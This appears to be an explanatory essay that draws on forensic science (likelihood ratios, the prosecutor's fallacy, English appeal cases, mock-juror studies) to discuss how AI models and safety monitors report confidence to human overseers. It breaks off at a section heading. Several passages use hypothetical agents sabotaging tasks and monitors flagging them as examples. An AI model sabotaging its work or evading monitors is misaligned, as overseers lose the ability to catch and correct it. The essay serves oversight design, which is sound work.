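# How AI systems should report uncertainty to their human overseers: lessons from forensic science

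## Who reports, who decides, and how evidence changes a probability

Forensic science uses scientific methods to answer questions in legal cases, such as whether a bloodstain came from a particular suspect. Forensic scientists can rarely answer with certainty, but judges and jurors have to use their findings to reach a verdict. Forensic scientists have argued for decades about how to word a finding so that a court gives it the right weight, and psychologists have run experiments on how readers interpret different wordings.

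People who use artificial intelligence (AI) now face a version of the same problem. AI models write software, analyse data and carry out long tasks, and they can give a confidence level with their results. Separate monitoring systems look for misbehaviour and raise alerts. Whoever receives these reports must decide how to act, often with no practical way to review the reasoning behind them. Uncertain evidence follows the same arithmetic in both fields. But the forensic experiments mostly used people playing the part of jurors, so they cannot establish on their own whether people misread evidence from AI in the same ways.

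### The examiner and the court

In a typical case, an examiner compares a trace from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect. Thompson (2018), in *How Should Forensic Scientists Present Source Conclusions?*, explains the logic with fingerprints. The examiner weighs the hypothesis that the same finger made both prints against the hypothesis that different fingers made them. Suppose the ridge patterns look alike apart from a few small discrepancies. The examiner has to judge how probable those discrepancies would be if one finger had made both prints, since a finger can slip or twist and distort the mark. The examiner also has to judge how probable such a close resemblance would be if different fingers had made them, which depends on how rare the shared features are. Any conclusion about the source has to start from the balance between these two probabilities. Thompson points out that deciding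 whether two prints "match", as fingerprint examiners used to describe their work, rests on the same probabilities whether or not the examiner recognises it.

The court cannot repeat the comparison. According to the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), the current guidance for England and Wales, criminal courts admit expert opinion only where they need information that probably lies outside their own knowledge and experience. This rule makes it almost certain that the reader cannot check the expert's work. In *Fundamentals of Probability and Statistical Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (2010), Aitken, Roberts and Jackson warned that a general education does not equip jurors for statistical reasoning and that lawyers may be little better at it. They added that experts' own errors had contributed to some notorious miscarriages of justice.

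The examiner lacks much of what the court knows, such as alibis, witness accounts and motives. The Forensic Science Regulator wants examiners to see only the information they need for the task, which excludes such things as the suspect's previous convictions. Deciding which account of events is true requires all the evidence, so the guidance leaves that question to the court. In some cases, though, the expert is also the person who decides. *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments* (Thompson, Vuille and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of coroners, who in some jurisdictions determine the cause of a death themselves and so should weigh all the evidence, scientific or not.

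### The model, the monitor and the overseer

In AI oversight, the *overseer* is the person who must decide whether to accept, check or stop what an AI system does. Some reports come from the model that did the work. A coding agent might submit a bug fix and report a 90% chance that it is correct. That figure is the model's *stated confidence*, its own report, in numbers or words, of how likely its answer is to be correct. Other reports come from a *monitor*, a system, often itself an AI model, that examines another model's behaviour and flags suspected problems. A monitor might process an agent's overnight log and give a high suspicion score to the step where the agent changed a permission setting. The overseer may lack the time to read the log or the skill to judge the fix.

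The comparison with a court is inexact in places. A model that reports on its own work fills the roles of both examiner and suspect. Jurors generally have to decide on the evidence the parties present, but an overseer can order further checks. An overseer may also receive hundreds of reports from the same source and, by keeping records, can learn how often they turn out to be right, whereas a juror usually hears one case. The two settings have also begun to overlap. *Algorithms on Trial* (Sallavaci, 2025) describes how AI and advanced forensic software already make possible examinations and expert opinions for criminal trials that nobody could have produced before.

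### Odds and the likelihood ratio

A *probability* is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely a claim is, given what a particular person knows. *Odds* express the same information as the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again.

*Prior odds* are the odds that a claim is true before someone considers the new evidence, and *posterior odds* are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* connects them. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if one claim is true than if the rival claim is true. With E for the evidence, H₁ and H₂ for the two claims, and a vertical bar for "given":

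likelihood ratio = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, then gives the effect of the evidence:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The probability that H₁ and E are both true equals P(E) × P(H₁ | E) and also P(H₁) × P(E | H₁). The same holds for H₂. Dividing the H₁ equation by the H₂ equation cancels P(E) and proves the rule. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds on H₁, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

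Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, describe someone who puts the probability of a suspect's guilt at 20%, then learns that the suspect and the perpetrator share a blood type found in 10% of the population. A guilty suspect would certainly match, and an innocent one would match with probability 0.1, so the likelihood ratio is 10. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 10 gives odds of 10 to 4, which is a probability of 71%.

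Forensic scientists often report only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, the *random match probability*, which is the chance that an item picked at random from the relevant population would match the evidence. If the true source is certain to match, the likelihood ratio is one divided by this number, so a random match probability of 1 in 1,000 gives a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Thompson cautions that this calculation fails when the samples differ in some small way that the true source would not always produce. If the true source would give the observed result only half the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 500, and an expert who reports only the 1 in 1,000 overstates the strength of the evidence.

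### A bloodstain in a town of 10,000

Suppose that one of a town's 10,000 residents left a bloodstain at a crime scene, and that all residents are initially equally likely to have left it. For a given resident, the prior odds are 1 to 9,999. A laboratory finds that this resident's blood has the same characteristics as the stain, and that 1 person in 1,000 has them. The likelihood ratio is 1,000. The posterior odds are therefore 1,000 to 9,999, or about 1 to 10, and the probability that this resident left the stain is about 9%.

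Counting the people who match gives the same answer. The true source is certain to match, and on average about ten of the other 9,999 residents will too, so the suspect is one of about eleven people who match. The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2017) gets 10% in a nearly identical example because it fixes the number of innocent people who match at nine.

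The 9% comes as much from the starting point as from the laboratory. Real suspects rarely come out of a hat. Motive, age or an alibi will make some residents far likelier sources than others, and the same blood result then leads somewhere quite different:

| What the court knows before the blood result | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 10,000 residents could be the source | 1 to 9,999 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
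| Only 100 people had access to the building | 1 to 99 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| Only 10 people had access | 1 to 9 | about 111 to 1 | 99.1% |
| The suspect is as likely as not to be the source | 1 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The examiner's work is the same in every row. In the top row, the evidence favours the suspect being the source by a factor of 1,000, but the suspect is still probably not the source. Because this can happen, the Forensic Science Regulator asks experts to explain in their reports that strong support for one account over another does not necessarily make that account the more likely of the two.

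### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy

A juror in the town might reason that because only 1 innocent person in 1,000 would match, there is only 1 chance in 1,000 that the suspect is innocent, and so a 99.9% chance that the suspect left the stain. The correct probability is 9%. The juror has mistaken the probability of the evidence given a claim for the probability of the claim given the evidence. This error is called the *prosecutor's fallacy*, and statisticians also call it transposing the conditional.

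Thompson and Schumann named the prosecutor's fallacy after talking with an experienced deputy district attorney, who insisted that a match on a blood type found in 10% of people meant a 90% chance of guilt. To show the error, they supposed that every lawyer owns a briefcase and that 10% of all people do. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer, but so few people are lawyers that most briefcase owners are probably not lawyers.

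In court, changing a few words can lead to this mistake. The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society describe the English trial of a man named Doheny, in which an expert put the chance of finding the combination of DNA and blood group in the stain at about 1 in 40 million. The prosecution then asked for the likelihood of its being anybody other than Doheny, and the expert gave the same figure. The Court of Appeal allowed the appeal and said that experts should not give an opinion on how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. People can easily make the same mistake with likelihood ratios, by turning "the findings are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the source" into "it is 1,000 times more probable that the suspect is the source".

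In the bottom row of the table, the suspect was as likely as not to be the source before anyone tested the blood, and 99.9% is the correct answer. A juror who commits the fallacy has in effect assumed these even prior odds without noticing. Some experts make the same assumption deliberately and call it neutral. Thompson and colleagues object that it ignores the rest of the case. In a paternity dispute, they observe, it would give an infertile cosmonaut who was in space at the time of conception the same prior odds as any other man.

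The *defense attorney's fallacy* is an error in the other direction, that of treating a match as worthless because other people would match too. In this case, the fallacy would be to conclude that the match proves nothing because about ten other residents of the town share the suspect's blood characteristics. The match raised the probability from 0.01% to 9%, a factor of roughly 900, and ruled out nearly everyone else in town. The Council of the Inns of Court and Royal Statistical Society define the fallacy slightly differently. They accept that most people who match are innocent, and locate the fallacy in using that fact to override the other evidence. Under either definition, a juror who hears about the ten other people and stops there commits the fallacy, but one who says "9% on the blood alone" and then considers the alibi has made no mistake. Experimental estimates of how often readers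 commit either fallacy vary widely.

### The same arithmetic for tests and monitors

Doctors and engineers use other terms to describe this kind of evidence. The *base rate* is the share of examined cases that are real problems. *Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that a test or monitor flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real problems.

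The Council of the Inns of Court and the Royal Statistical Society work through a medical example. Of 1,000 people, 10 have a disease. A test with a sensitivity of 80% detects 8 of them, and with a false alarm rate of 10% it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 107 positive results, 8 are correct, so the test's precision is about 7%. This is the posterior probability that someone who tests positive has the disease, and Bayes' rule gives the same figure. The base rate gives prior odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, which is 8, so the posterior odds are 8 to 99, or a probability of 8 in 107. *The logical structure of expert evidence in court* (2024) notes that the prosecutor's fallacy in law corresponds to mistaking a test's sensitivity for its precision in medicine.

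The numbers in the bloodstain example can also describe AI alerts. Suppose a monitor flags every run in which an agent sabotages its task, and also 1 in 1,000 harmless runs. If 1 run in 10,000 contains sabotage, the monitor will raise about eleven alerts per 10,000 runs, and one of them will be real. An overseer who takes the false alarm rate of 0.1% to mean 99.9% certainty commits the prosecutor's fallacy and may shut down a harmless agent. Another overseer, who notices that ten in eleven alerts are false and stops opening them, commits the defense attorney's fallacy, because reading those eleven logs instead of all 10,000 would have found the sabotage. Real monitors also miss some sabotage, and developers have to measure their precision.

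The base rate is the right starting point only for an overseer who knows nothing else about the run. The prior odds may need to be higher for an agent that has access to payment systems or has misbehaved before, and the overseer may know this when the monitor does not. A model's stated confidence is also hard to interpret, because a figure of 90% is a probability for the conclusion and already includes a prior that the overseer cannot see.

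### What the designer of a report has to decide

A designer of reports for overseers must therefore first decide whether to state the strength of the evidence, which leaves the prior odds to the overseer, or the probability of the conclusion. The designer must then choose a format. Numbers are exact, but readers easily mistake the probability of the evidence given a conclusion for the probability of the conclusion given the evidence. Phrases such as "strong support" read more naturally but mean different things to different people, and a flat verdict such as "no problems found" omits the uncertainty. If a model states its confidence, the designer has to make sure that the figure helps predict whether the model is right. A monitor's raw score needs a threshold and some context before a person can use it as an alert.

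The designer also has to decide which error rates to state and how strong a claim the available tests support. When several findings bear on one question, someone has to combine them without counting the same evidence twice. Someone also has to write the report and test whether overseers understand it, since a reader can still come away from a correct report believing a probability is 99.9% when it is 9%.

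## Choosing what to report: the strength of the evidence or the probability of the conclusion

Forensic examiners disagree about how much of the Bayes' rule calculation they should do themselves. Some report only how strongly their findings favour one account over another. Others also report the probability that the suspect left the trace, which requires them to choose prior odds.

### Three schools of reporting

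Thompson sorts examiners' conclusions into three kinds. In a *balance of likelihoods* statement, the examiner says how much more probable the findings are under one hypothesis than under the other, either as a likelihood ratio or in words. European examiners often report this way. American laboratories do so for stains containing several people's DNA, where the analyst might compare the hypothesis that the DNA came from the suspect and an unknown person with the hypothesis that it came from two unknown people.

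*Match, then rarity* statements come from a two-step procedure that is more common in the United States. The examiner looks for differences that would rule out a common source and, if there are none, considers how rare the shared features are. DNA analysts usually give the rarity as a random match probability. Fingerprint examiners traditionally went further and declared an identification, because they held that the shared features were unique. The US National Academy of Sciences concluded in 2009 that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to be able to tie evidence to one particular source. Even if every fingerprint is unique, examiners can still confuse prints from two fingers when a print is unclear, just as people can confuse two faces in a bad photograph.

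The first step also has a weakness when the features are measurements. A slight difference in the measurements can decide whether two samples fall within the examiner's threshold and so "match", even though it barely changes the evidence. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, call this the cliff-edge effect and prefer a likelihood ratio calculated directly from the measurements.

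In a *source probability* statement, the examiner says how likely two items are to have a common source, for example that there is a 99% chance that the suspect made a bite mark. Some fingerprint examiners now reach identifications in a similar way. They concede that a print's features may not be unique in the world, but reason that few people had access to the scene and that no one else in such a small group is likely to have the same features. Thompson accepts the logic but is concerned that the two sides may dispute at trial how large the group is and whether the suspect belongs to it.

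| School | Typical statement | What the examiner has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of likelihoods | The findings are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect is the source than if someone else is | The probability of the findings under each hypothesis |
| Match, then rarity | The profiles match, and 1 person in 1,000 has this profile | Whether the items differ, and how common the shared features are |
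| Source probability | There is a 99% chance that the suspect is the source | The probability of the findings under each hypothesis, and the prior odds |

### The case for leaving the prior to the court

Suppose a bloodstain and a suspect share a DNA profile that occurs in one person in a million. Thompson asks whether an examiner could conclude that the blood probably came from the suspect. More than 300 people in a country the size of the United States are likely to have that profile. As in the town of 10,000, the probability that the suspect is the source depends on the other evidence. If the police found the suspect by searching a database and have no other evidence, the probability is about a third of 1%. If other evidence had already made the odds even, the match would raise them to a million to one.

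The court is responsible for judging the other evidence, and an examiner who takes it into account both intrudes on that role and risks having the evidence counted twice. An examiner who knows that the suspect admitted touching a glass has good reason to think the fingerprint on it is the suspect's. If that knowledge shapes the fingerprint report, jurors will weigh the admission once when they hear it and again, without realising, when they hear about the fingerprint. An examiner who reports a likelihood ratio can avoid both problems. As the statistics blog StatsChat (2011) explains, the ratio lets the expert comment only on the evidence, which is all the court has asked for.

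Thompson does not completely rule out source probabilities. He argues that examiners who give them have a special obligation to disclose what they assumed about the other evidence, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the conclusion is reasonable.

### How the English courts responded

The DNA match was the only evidence against the defendant in *R v Adams*, an English rape case. The victim had described a man in his twenties, but Adams was 37. She did not pick him out at an identity parade, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The prosecution put the random match probability at 1 in 200 million, while the defence argued for 1 in 20 million or even 1 in 2 million. The defence then called a statistician to teach the jurors Bayes' theorem, so they could combine the DNA match with the evidence in Adams's favour. They convicted him. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in April 1996,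 and the case summary *Regina v Adams* quotes its objection that Bayes' theorem "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity".

At the retrial, statisticians from both sides drew up a questionnaire for any jurors who wanted to use the method. These jurors were to estimate, for instance, how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely if he was not. Each pair of estimates gave a likelihood ratio for one piece of evidence. The second jury also convicted Adams, and the Court of Appeal dismissed a further appeal and again criticised the method.

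In July 1996, in a case involving a different man named Adams, the same court suggested what judges should tell jurors instead. According to the summary *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, the judge should explain that the defendant belongs to a small group of men who share the DNA characteristics, and ask whether all the evidence makes the jurors sure that he, and not one of the others, left the stain. This explanation states the match and then its rarity, and it leads jurors through the arithmetic of Bayes' rule by counting people, without a formula.

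In *R v Adams* the court objected to jurors doing calculations, and in *R v T* (2010) it objected to an expert doing them. A jury had convicted T of murder partly on shoeprint evidence from the Forensic Science Service, then a major provider of forensic work to the English police. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011) describe the examiner's method in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*. The pattern on T's trainers appeared on 20% of the shoes in the laboratory's database, which gave a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.2, or 5. About half of the relevant trainers would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. The examiner multiplied these by ratios for size and damage and got roughly 100. This counted as "moderate support" on the service's verbal scale, and the written report included that phrase but none of the calculation.

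Under cross-examination, the examiner gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole pattern over ten years, and British shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes over seven years. The periods differ, but jurors who compared the two numbers would have concluded that about 1 pair in 380 had the pattern, while the laboratory's own figure was 1 in 5. They could easily have thought the evidence much stronger than the examiner did.

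The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. It rejected the method and condemned the failure to disclose it. The database held 8,122 shoes, while some 42 million were sold every year. The judges ruled that experts should not use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with "a firm statistical base". In some cases they preferred an examiner to say only that the shoe "could have made" the mark. According to the summary *T, Regina v*, an examiner who went further should make clear that the view was subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

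### Why statisticians objected to *R v T*

Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for openness but thought the court had drawn the wrong lesson from it. If an expert sets out a ratio for each feature, the other side can check the ratios, as a second expert did in T's own case. They have nothing to check if the expert says only that the shoe "could have made" the mark, which is equally true of every other shoe with the same sole. Jurors may also hear "could have made" as "probably made", because they assume the prosecution would not present trivial evidence. In Barry George's earlier appeal against his murder conviction, a particle of gunshot residue found in his pocket turned out to be just as likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun. The likelihood ratio was 1, so the particle was worthless as evidence, yet an expert could truthfully have testified that it "could have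 come" from the shooting.

The court's objection to the data was also weaker than it seemed. Pollsters predict elections from about 1,000 voters, so a sample of 8,122 shoes is not too small just because shops sell millions. Redmayne and colleagues thought the relevant question was whether the data could justify a conclusion as cautious as "moderate support". They added that a database of suspects' shoes may be a better guide than national sales to what people who leave marks at crime scenes wear. Using the database also favoured the defence in this case.

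Geoffrey Morrison made a more basic objection in *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* (2012). He argued that the framework is a form of logic, which an examiner can use with or without a database. Any opinion about the shoe depends on how common its sole pattern is, and forbidding the framework does not remove the uncertainty about that. Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement on evaluating evidence. Berger and colleagues expanded on it in *Evidence evaluation* (2011), fearing that courts would take the judgment to reject logical interpretation in general.

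Professor Jamieson of The Forensic Institute, who reviewed the papers after the trial, found no clear basis for the strength of evidence that the examiner had derived. He accepted that shoeprint comparisons can be useful, but thought the field could support no more than a very rough estimate of their value. His criticism concerns the inputs to the ratio, and it would apply equally to an opinion reached without one.

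Later rulings softened the decision. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) discusses *R v South*, decided a year after that decision, in which the Court of Appeal allowed an expert to give the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio when its exact value was uncertain. According to the paper, an expert could even give a source probability, provided that it was a personal judgment from experience and did not come from systematic data. Oddly, the courts were thus more comfortable with a source probability, which depends on an unstated prior, than with a calculated likelihood ratio, which doesn't need one. In a 2013 judgment on DNA findings (The National Archives), the court also rejected the argument that an expert needs match statistics before giving any opinion on a finding's value as evidence.

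### "Numbers from nowhere"

The legal scholar Michael Risinger shared some of the English judges' unease. DNA analysts can calculate a likelihood ratio from databases, but examiners of handwriting, tool marks or bite marks often have little data on how common particular features are, so they rely on experience. Risinger called the resulting ratios "numbers from nowhere" and warned that they can hide how weak the inputs are.

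Advocates of subjective ratios reply, in Thompson's account, that an examiner who draws any conclusion has already judged these probabilities, and that one who cannot judge them should not report a conclusion. They add that stating the judgment as a number at least exposes it to challenge. Thompson sees some merit in both sides. An examiner may be justified in thinking the findings far more probable under one hypothesis but unable to say whether that means 100 times or 10,000 times, in which case a precise figure would be misleading. But the phrase "far more probable" can hide a weak basis just as easily as a number can.

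The advocates are right that an examiner who leaves out the number still relies on a guess. But they have not shown that the guesses are good, and one test suggests that many are not. In a study that Morrison and colleagues describe, handwriting examiners' estimates of how often particular features occur were wrong by 20 percentage points on average. An examiner who thought a feature occurred in 25% of people's writing, when it occurred in 5%, would report a likelihood ratio of 4 instead of 20. Morrison and colleagues support the likelihood ratio framework but criticise subjective ratios that nobody has calibrated or validated.

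### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised an objection that applies even when the data are good. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, pointed out that Bayes' rule describes how one person should update that person's own beliefs. When an examiner hands a ratio to a juror, the juror is invited to use a different equation:

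juror's posterior odds = juror's prior odds × examiner's likelihood ratio

Lund and Iyer call this a hybrid and find no basis for it in Bayesian decision theory. The examiner's ratio depends on choices that the juror might have made differently, such as which other people could have left the trace and which statistical model fits the data. In one example, the examiner compares glass from a broken window with fragments found on a suspect. The same measurements gave a likelihood ratio of 196, 184 or 72, depending on how the analyst smoothed the data on other windows.

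*Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) uses a coin-tossing machine to show that people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same data and reach different probabilities. The machine produces five heads and then three tails. Someone who is sure that the machine is fair puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.5. Someone who starts with no view about its bias arrives at 0.6. Someone who suspects that each toss depends on the one before gets 0.325.

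Lund and Iyer propose that jurors treat the examiner's opinion as evidence and ask how likely the examiner would be to give it under each hypothesis. A juror who hears "identified" might assume only that examiners say this more often when it is true than when it is false. If the juror considers every pair of rates that fits this assumption equally plausible, they should assign the word a likelihood ratio of only 2. If the juror then learns that, in tests with known answers, the examiner said "identified" in 95% of same-source cases and 5% of different-source cases, the ratio rises towards 19 as the number of tests grows. Jurors would not do this calculation in practice, but it shows why Lund and Iyer want reports to include test results.

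Some critics replied that this was a straw man, since nobody had ever denied that jurors must use their own likelihood ratios. Lund and Iyer answered by quoting forensic texts that tell the scientist to supply "the" ratio and never mention the juror's. Advocates of the likelihood ratio approach do often concede that the ratio is personal, and *A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation*, a guide to the approach, states this explicitly.

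Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018), in a commentary also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, defended the ratio with a proof by the statistician I. J. Good. Let x be the probability of the evidence if H₁ is true and y its probability if H₂ is true, and suppose that the value of the evidence is some function f(x, y). Now add an irrelevant fact with probability θ, such as a coin landing heads in another town. The probabilities of the two facts together are θx and θy. An irrelevant fact should not change the value of the evidence, so

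f(x, y) = f(θx, θy) for every possible θ.

Only functions of the ratio x/y meet this condition. The difference x − y, for example, fails it because the coin toss would halve it. Aitken and colleagues concluded that the likelihood ratio is the only logically admissible way to evaluate evidence.

Lund and Iyer accept the proof that anyone who weighs evidence needs a likelihood ratio, but they argue that the proof does not show that a juror should use the examiner's. They are right, but their objection has limited practical effect. By their own account, a juror may reasonably use the examiner's ratio when there is good reason to think that the juror's own would be close to it, and large, relevant datasets make that more likely. Their argument also does not favour reporting source probabilities, because an examiner who reports one asks the court to accept a personal prior as well as a personal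 likelihood ratio.

Lund and Iyer (2024) argued in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* that logic does not dictate the form of an expert's opinion, so long as readers can find out how well the expert performs. Most forensic bodies have nevertheless chosen the likelihood ratio. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended in 2015 that examiners always use one to evaluate a source conclusion, even when they must judge the probabilities subjectively. Morrison and colleagues list similar endorsements from the Royal Statistical Society, the American Statistical Association, the Forensic Science Regulator and others. They also include ISO 21043-4, part of a 2025 international standard for forensic science, among the publications that advocate putting likelihood ratios into words. These endorsements do not settle Lund and Iyer's objection,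 and *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that there is still less agreement about how experts should provide the ratio than about its role in Bayes' rule.

### What a model should report

Forensic scientists developed these rules for courts, so we have to infer how they apply to AI. The reasons behind a rule are a better guide than the rule itself. An examiner leaves out the prior because the court has heard evidence that the examiner has not, and because the law reserves the decision for the court.

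Neither reason applies when someone asks a model a factual question, such as whether two medicines interact. The model already has most of the relevant background knowledge, and the person is asking because they lack it. A likelihood ratio would be nearly useless to them, because they would have to supply prior odds on the subject they asked about. It makes more sense for the model to report the probability that its answer is correct, provided that its stated confidence has some relation to its accuracy.

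The forensic concern also applies when the overseer knows something relevant. Suppose a coding agent reports a 90% chance that a memory leak crashed a server, and the overseer knows that the building lost power that night. The overseer cannot tell whether the agent has already allowed for the power cut. Thompson's condition for source probabilities seems right here too, so the agent should say what its figure takes into account.

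### What a monitor should report

A monitor's position is much more like the examiner's. It supplies one piece of evidence, while the overseer may have other information, such as that an engineer approved the suspicious action. This favours stating the strength of the evidence separately.

Another reason to report the strength of the evidence is that one monitor may watch many kinds of work. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* points out that a likelihood ratio, unlike precision, does not change with the base rate. Suppose a monitor flags half of all runs with sabotage and 1 in 1,000 harmless runs, so that an alert has a likelihood ratio of 500. If 1 run in 10,000 involves sabotage, the probability of sabotage after an alert is about 5%. If 1 in 100 does, it is about 83%. Printing "5%" on every alert would mislead overseers in the second setting, but it would be correct in both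 to say that an alert is 500 times more likely for a run with sabotage than for a harmless one. The ratio can still change if the monitor watches a different kind of run. An agent that tests computer security does many alarming things for good reasons, and if the monitor flagged 1 in 100 of its harmless runs and still half of those with sabotage, the ratio would drop to 50.

The argument against reporting only the strength of the evidence is that the overseer may not know what prior odds to use. Jurors hear the rest of the case, but an overseer may have only an alert that the monitor picked out from thousands of runs. An overseer who is given a likelihood ratio of 500 and assumes even prior odds without thinking will arrive at a probability of 99.8%. The developer, who may have records from many deployments, could have supplied a far better starting point.

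A report could therefore give three separate items:

- **Strength:** an alert like this is 500 times more probable in a run with sabotage than in a harmless run.
- **Base rate:** about 1 in 10,000 runs of this kind involves sabotage.
- **Resulting probability:** from these two figures, the chance of sabotage in this run is about 5%.

An overseer who knows nothing else can use the 5%. An overseer who has reason to think sabotage is more likely with this agent, perhaps 1 run in 100, can use that as the base rate instead and get 83%. Because the items are separate, the overseer can also see what the final figure already includes.

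The base rate is likely to be the weakest of the three numbers. Developers can count only the sabotage that somebody discovered, and they have a commercial interest in a low number. Risinger's complaint about numbers from nowhere could apply to the base rate as much as to any handwriting examiner's ratio. If the developer can say only that the true rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the resulting probability is between 0.5% and 33%, and the report should give that range instead of a single figure. Designers also can't assume that overseers will use three numbers correctly, since mock jurors often misread a single number.

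## Reporting strength in numbers: what readers do with them

In the 1970s and 1980s, a few American appeals courts refused to let jurors hear how rare a matching blood type or hair was, because they expected jurors to give the number too much weight. Psychologists have since shown such numbers to students, members of the public, lawyers and judges. Some readers commit the prosecutor's fallacy and give the evidence too much weight, but most give it far less than Bayes' rule requires, and no numerical format has reliably corrected this.

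### Two experiments with students

Thompson and Schumann also tested how common the prosecutor's fallacy and the defense attorney's fallacy are. In their first experiment, 144 students read about a man in a ski mask who robbed a liquor store. The police caught a suspect nearby whose height, weight and clothing fitted the clerk's description, and they found the mask and the stolen money in a trash can. The students estimated the probability that the suspect was guilty, then estimated it again after reading that a hair from the mask was indistinguishable from the suspect's.

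Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance that the suspect's hair would match if he were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of one million. Both versions give a likelihood ratio of 50. Thompson and Schumann counted an answer of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy, because a reader can reach it by subtracting 2% from 100%. After the first wording, 22% of students gave this answer, compared with 4% after the second. Thompson and Schumann counted leaving the estimate unchanged as the defense attorney's fallacy. After the first wording, 8% of students did this, compared with 17% after the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

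About three quarters of the students committed neither fallacy, but the group as a whole still gave the hair evidence too little weight. The average estimate rose from 25% to 63%. If each student had applied Bayes' rule to their own first estimate, the average would have been 93%.

In the second experiment, Thompson and Schumann tested whether people can recognise the fallacies in someone else's argument. They had 73 students read about a killer who had left blood of a type that 1 person in 100 has. A detective noticed that one of the victim's neighbours was wearing a bandage and put the probability of his guilt at 10%, then learned that he had the same blood type. The students read one argument that committed the prosecutor's fallacy and another that committed the defense attorney's fallacy. After each one, they said what the detective should now believe.

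Bayes' rule gives 92%, but the students' average answer was 28%. Two thirds of them said at least once that the detective should not change his estimate at all. More students accepted the argument for ignoring the blood (68%) than the argument for the prosecutor's fallacy (29%), and only 16 students rejected both. Students in the first experiment may have overstated their own initial suspicions, but that cannot explain the low answers here, because the detective supplied the starting figure.

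### Measuring how far a number moves a reader

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 later papers in which people saw numerical likelihood ratios, often alongside other formats. The review concentrated on three tests of comprehension. *Sensitivity* means giving more weight to stronger evidence. *Orthodoxy* is stricter and means changing one's odds by the factor that Bayes' rule requires. *Coherence* means avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy.

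To test orthodoxy, researchers ask readers for their odds before and after they see the evidence. Dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds gives the *effective likelihood ratio*, which shows how much weight the reader gave the evidence. For example, a reader whose probability rises from 20% to 50% has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, an effective likelihood ratio of 4. If the expert had reported a likelihood ratio of 1,000, this reader treated the evidence as 250 times weaker than the expert did.

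In nearly every study, the average effective ratio was lower than the one the expert reported, and usually much lower. When the expert reported a ratio of 1 million, the median reader's effective ratio was often below ten. A ratio of ten raises a reader's probability from 20% to 71%, as in the earlier blood type example, while a ratio of 1 million should raise it to 99.9996%.

The format made little difference. In a study by Agnes Bali and colleagues, people read an expert's report of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, given as a likelihood ratio, as a random match probability or in words. The median effective ratio was below ten for all three formats. A study by Bayer and colleagues is a possible exception, since its median reader came within the right order of magnitude. But its answer scales were inconsistent, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the effective ratios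 were calculated.

Some of the shortfall comes from how researchers collect the answers. If readers can give only whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest possible effective ratio is 9,801, however convinced they are. In *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, Thompson and Newman (2015) had some readers choose instead from 17 options, from "impossible" through steps such as 1 chance in 1,000 to "certain". For DNA evidence, these readers came closer to Bayes' rule than readers who had to write down their own odds. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people were choosing a position on the list and would have chosen the same one if it had carried a different number.

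Readers seemed to do better on sensitivity, usually giving more weight to the larger of two ratios, but most of these studies compared a ratio of 100 or less with a far larger one. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested five ratios, readers responded about equally to 5 and 55, and more strongly, but again about equally, to 550, 5,500 and 550,000. In an experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues, a ratio of 450 had more effect than one of 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450.

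Morrison and colleagues suggest that readers may respond only to whether a ratio is above or below a threshold somewhere between 100 and 450. They inferred this by comparing studies that used different cases and readers, so it still needs a direct test. People can judge strength better when they see two numbers together. In another study in the review, most people recognized that a random match probability of 1 in 10 million is stronger evidence than one of 1 in 100,000, although 18% thought the reverse.

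### Why estimates of the prosecutor's fallacy range from 2% to 93%

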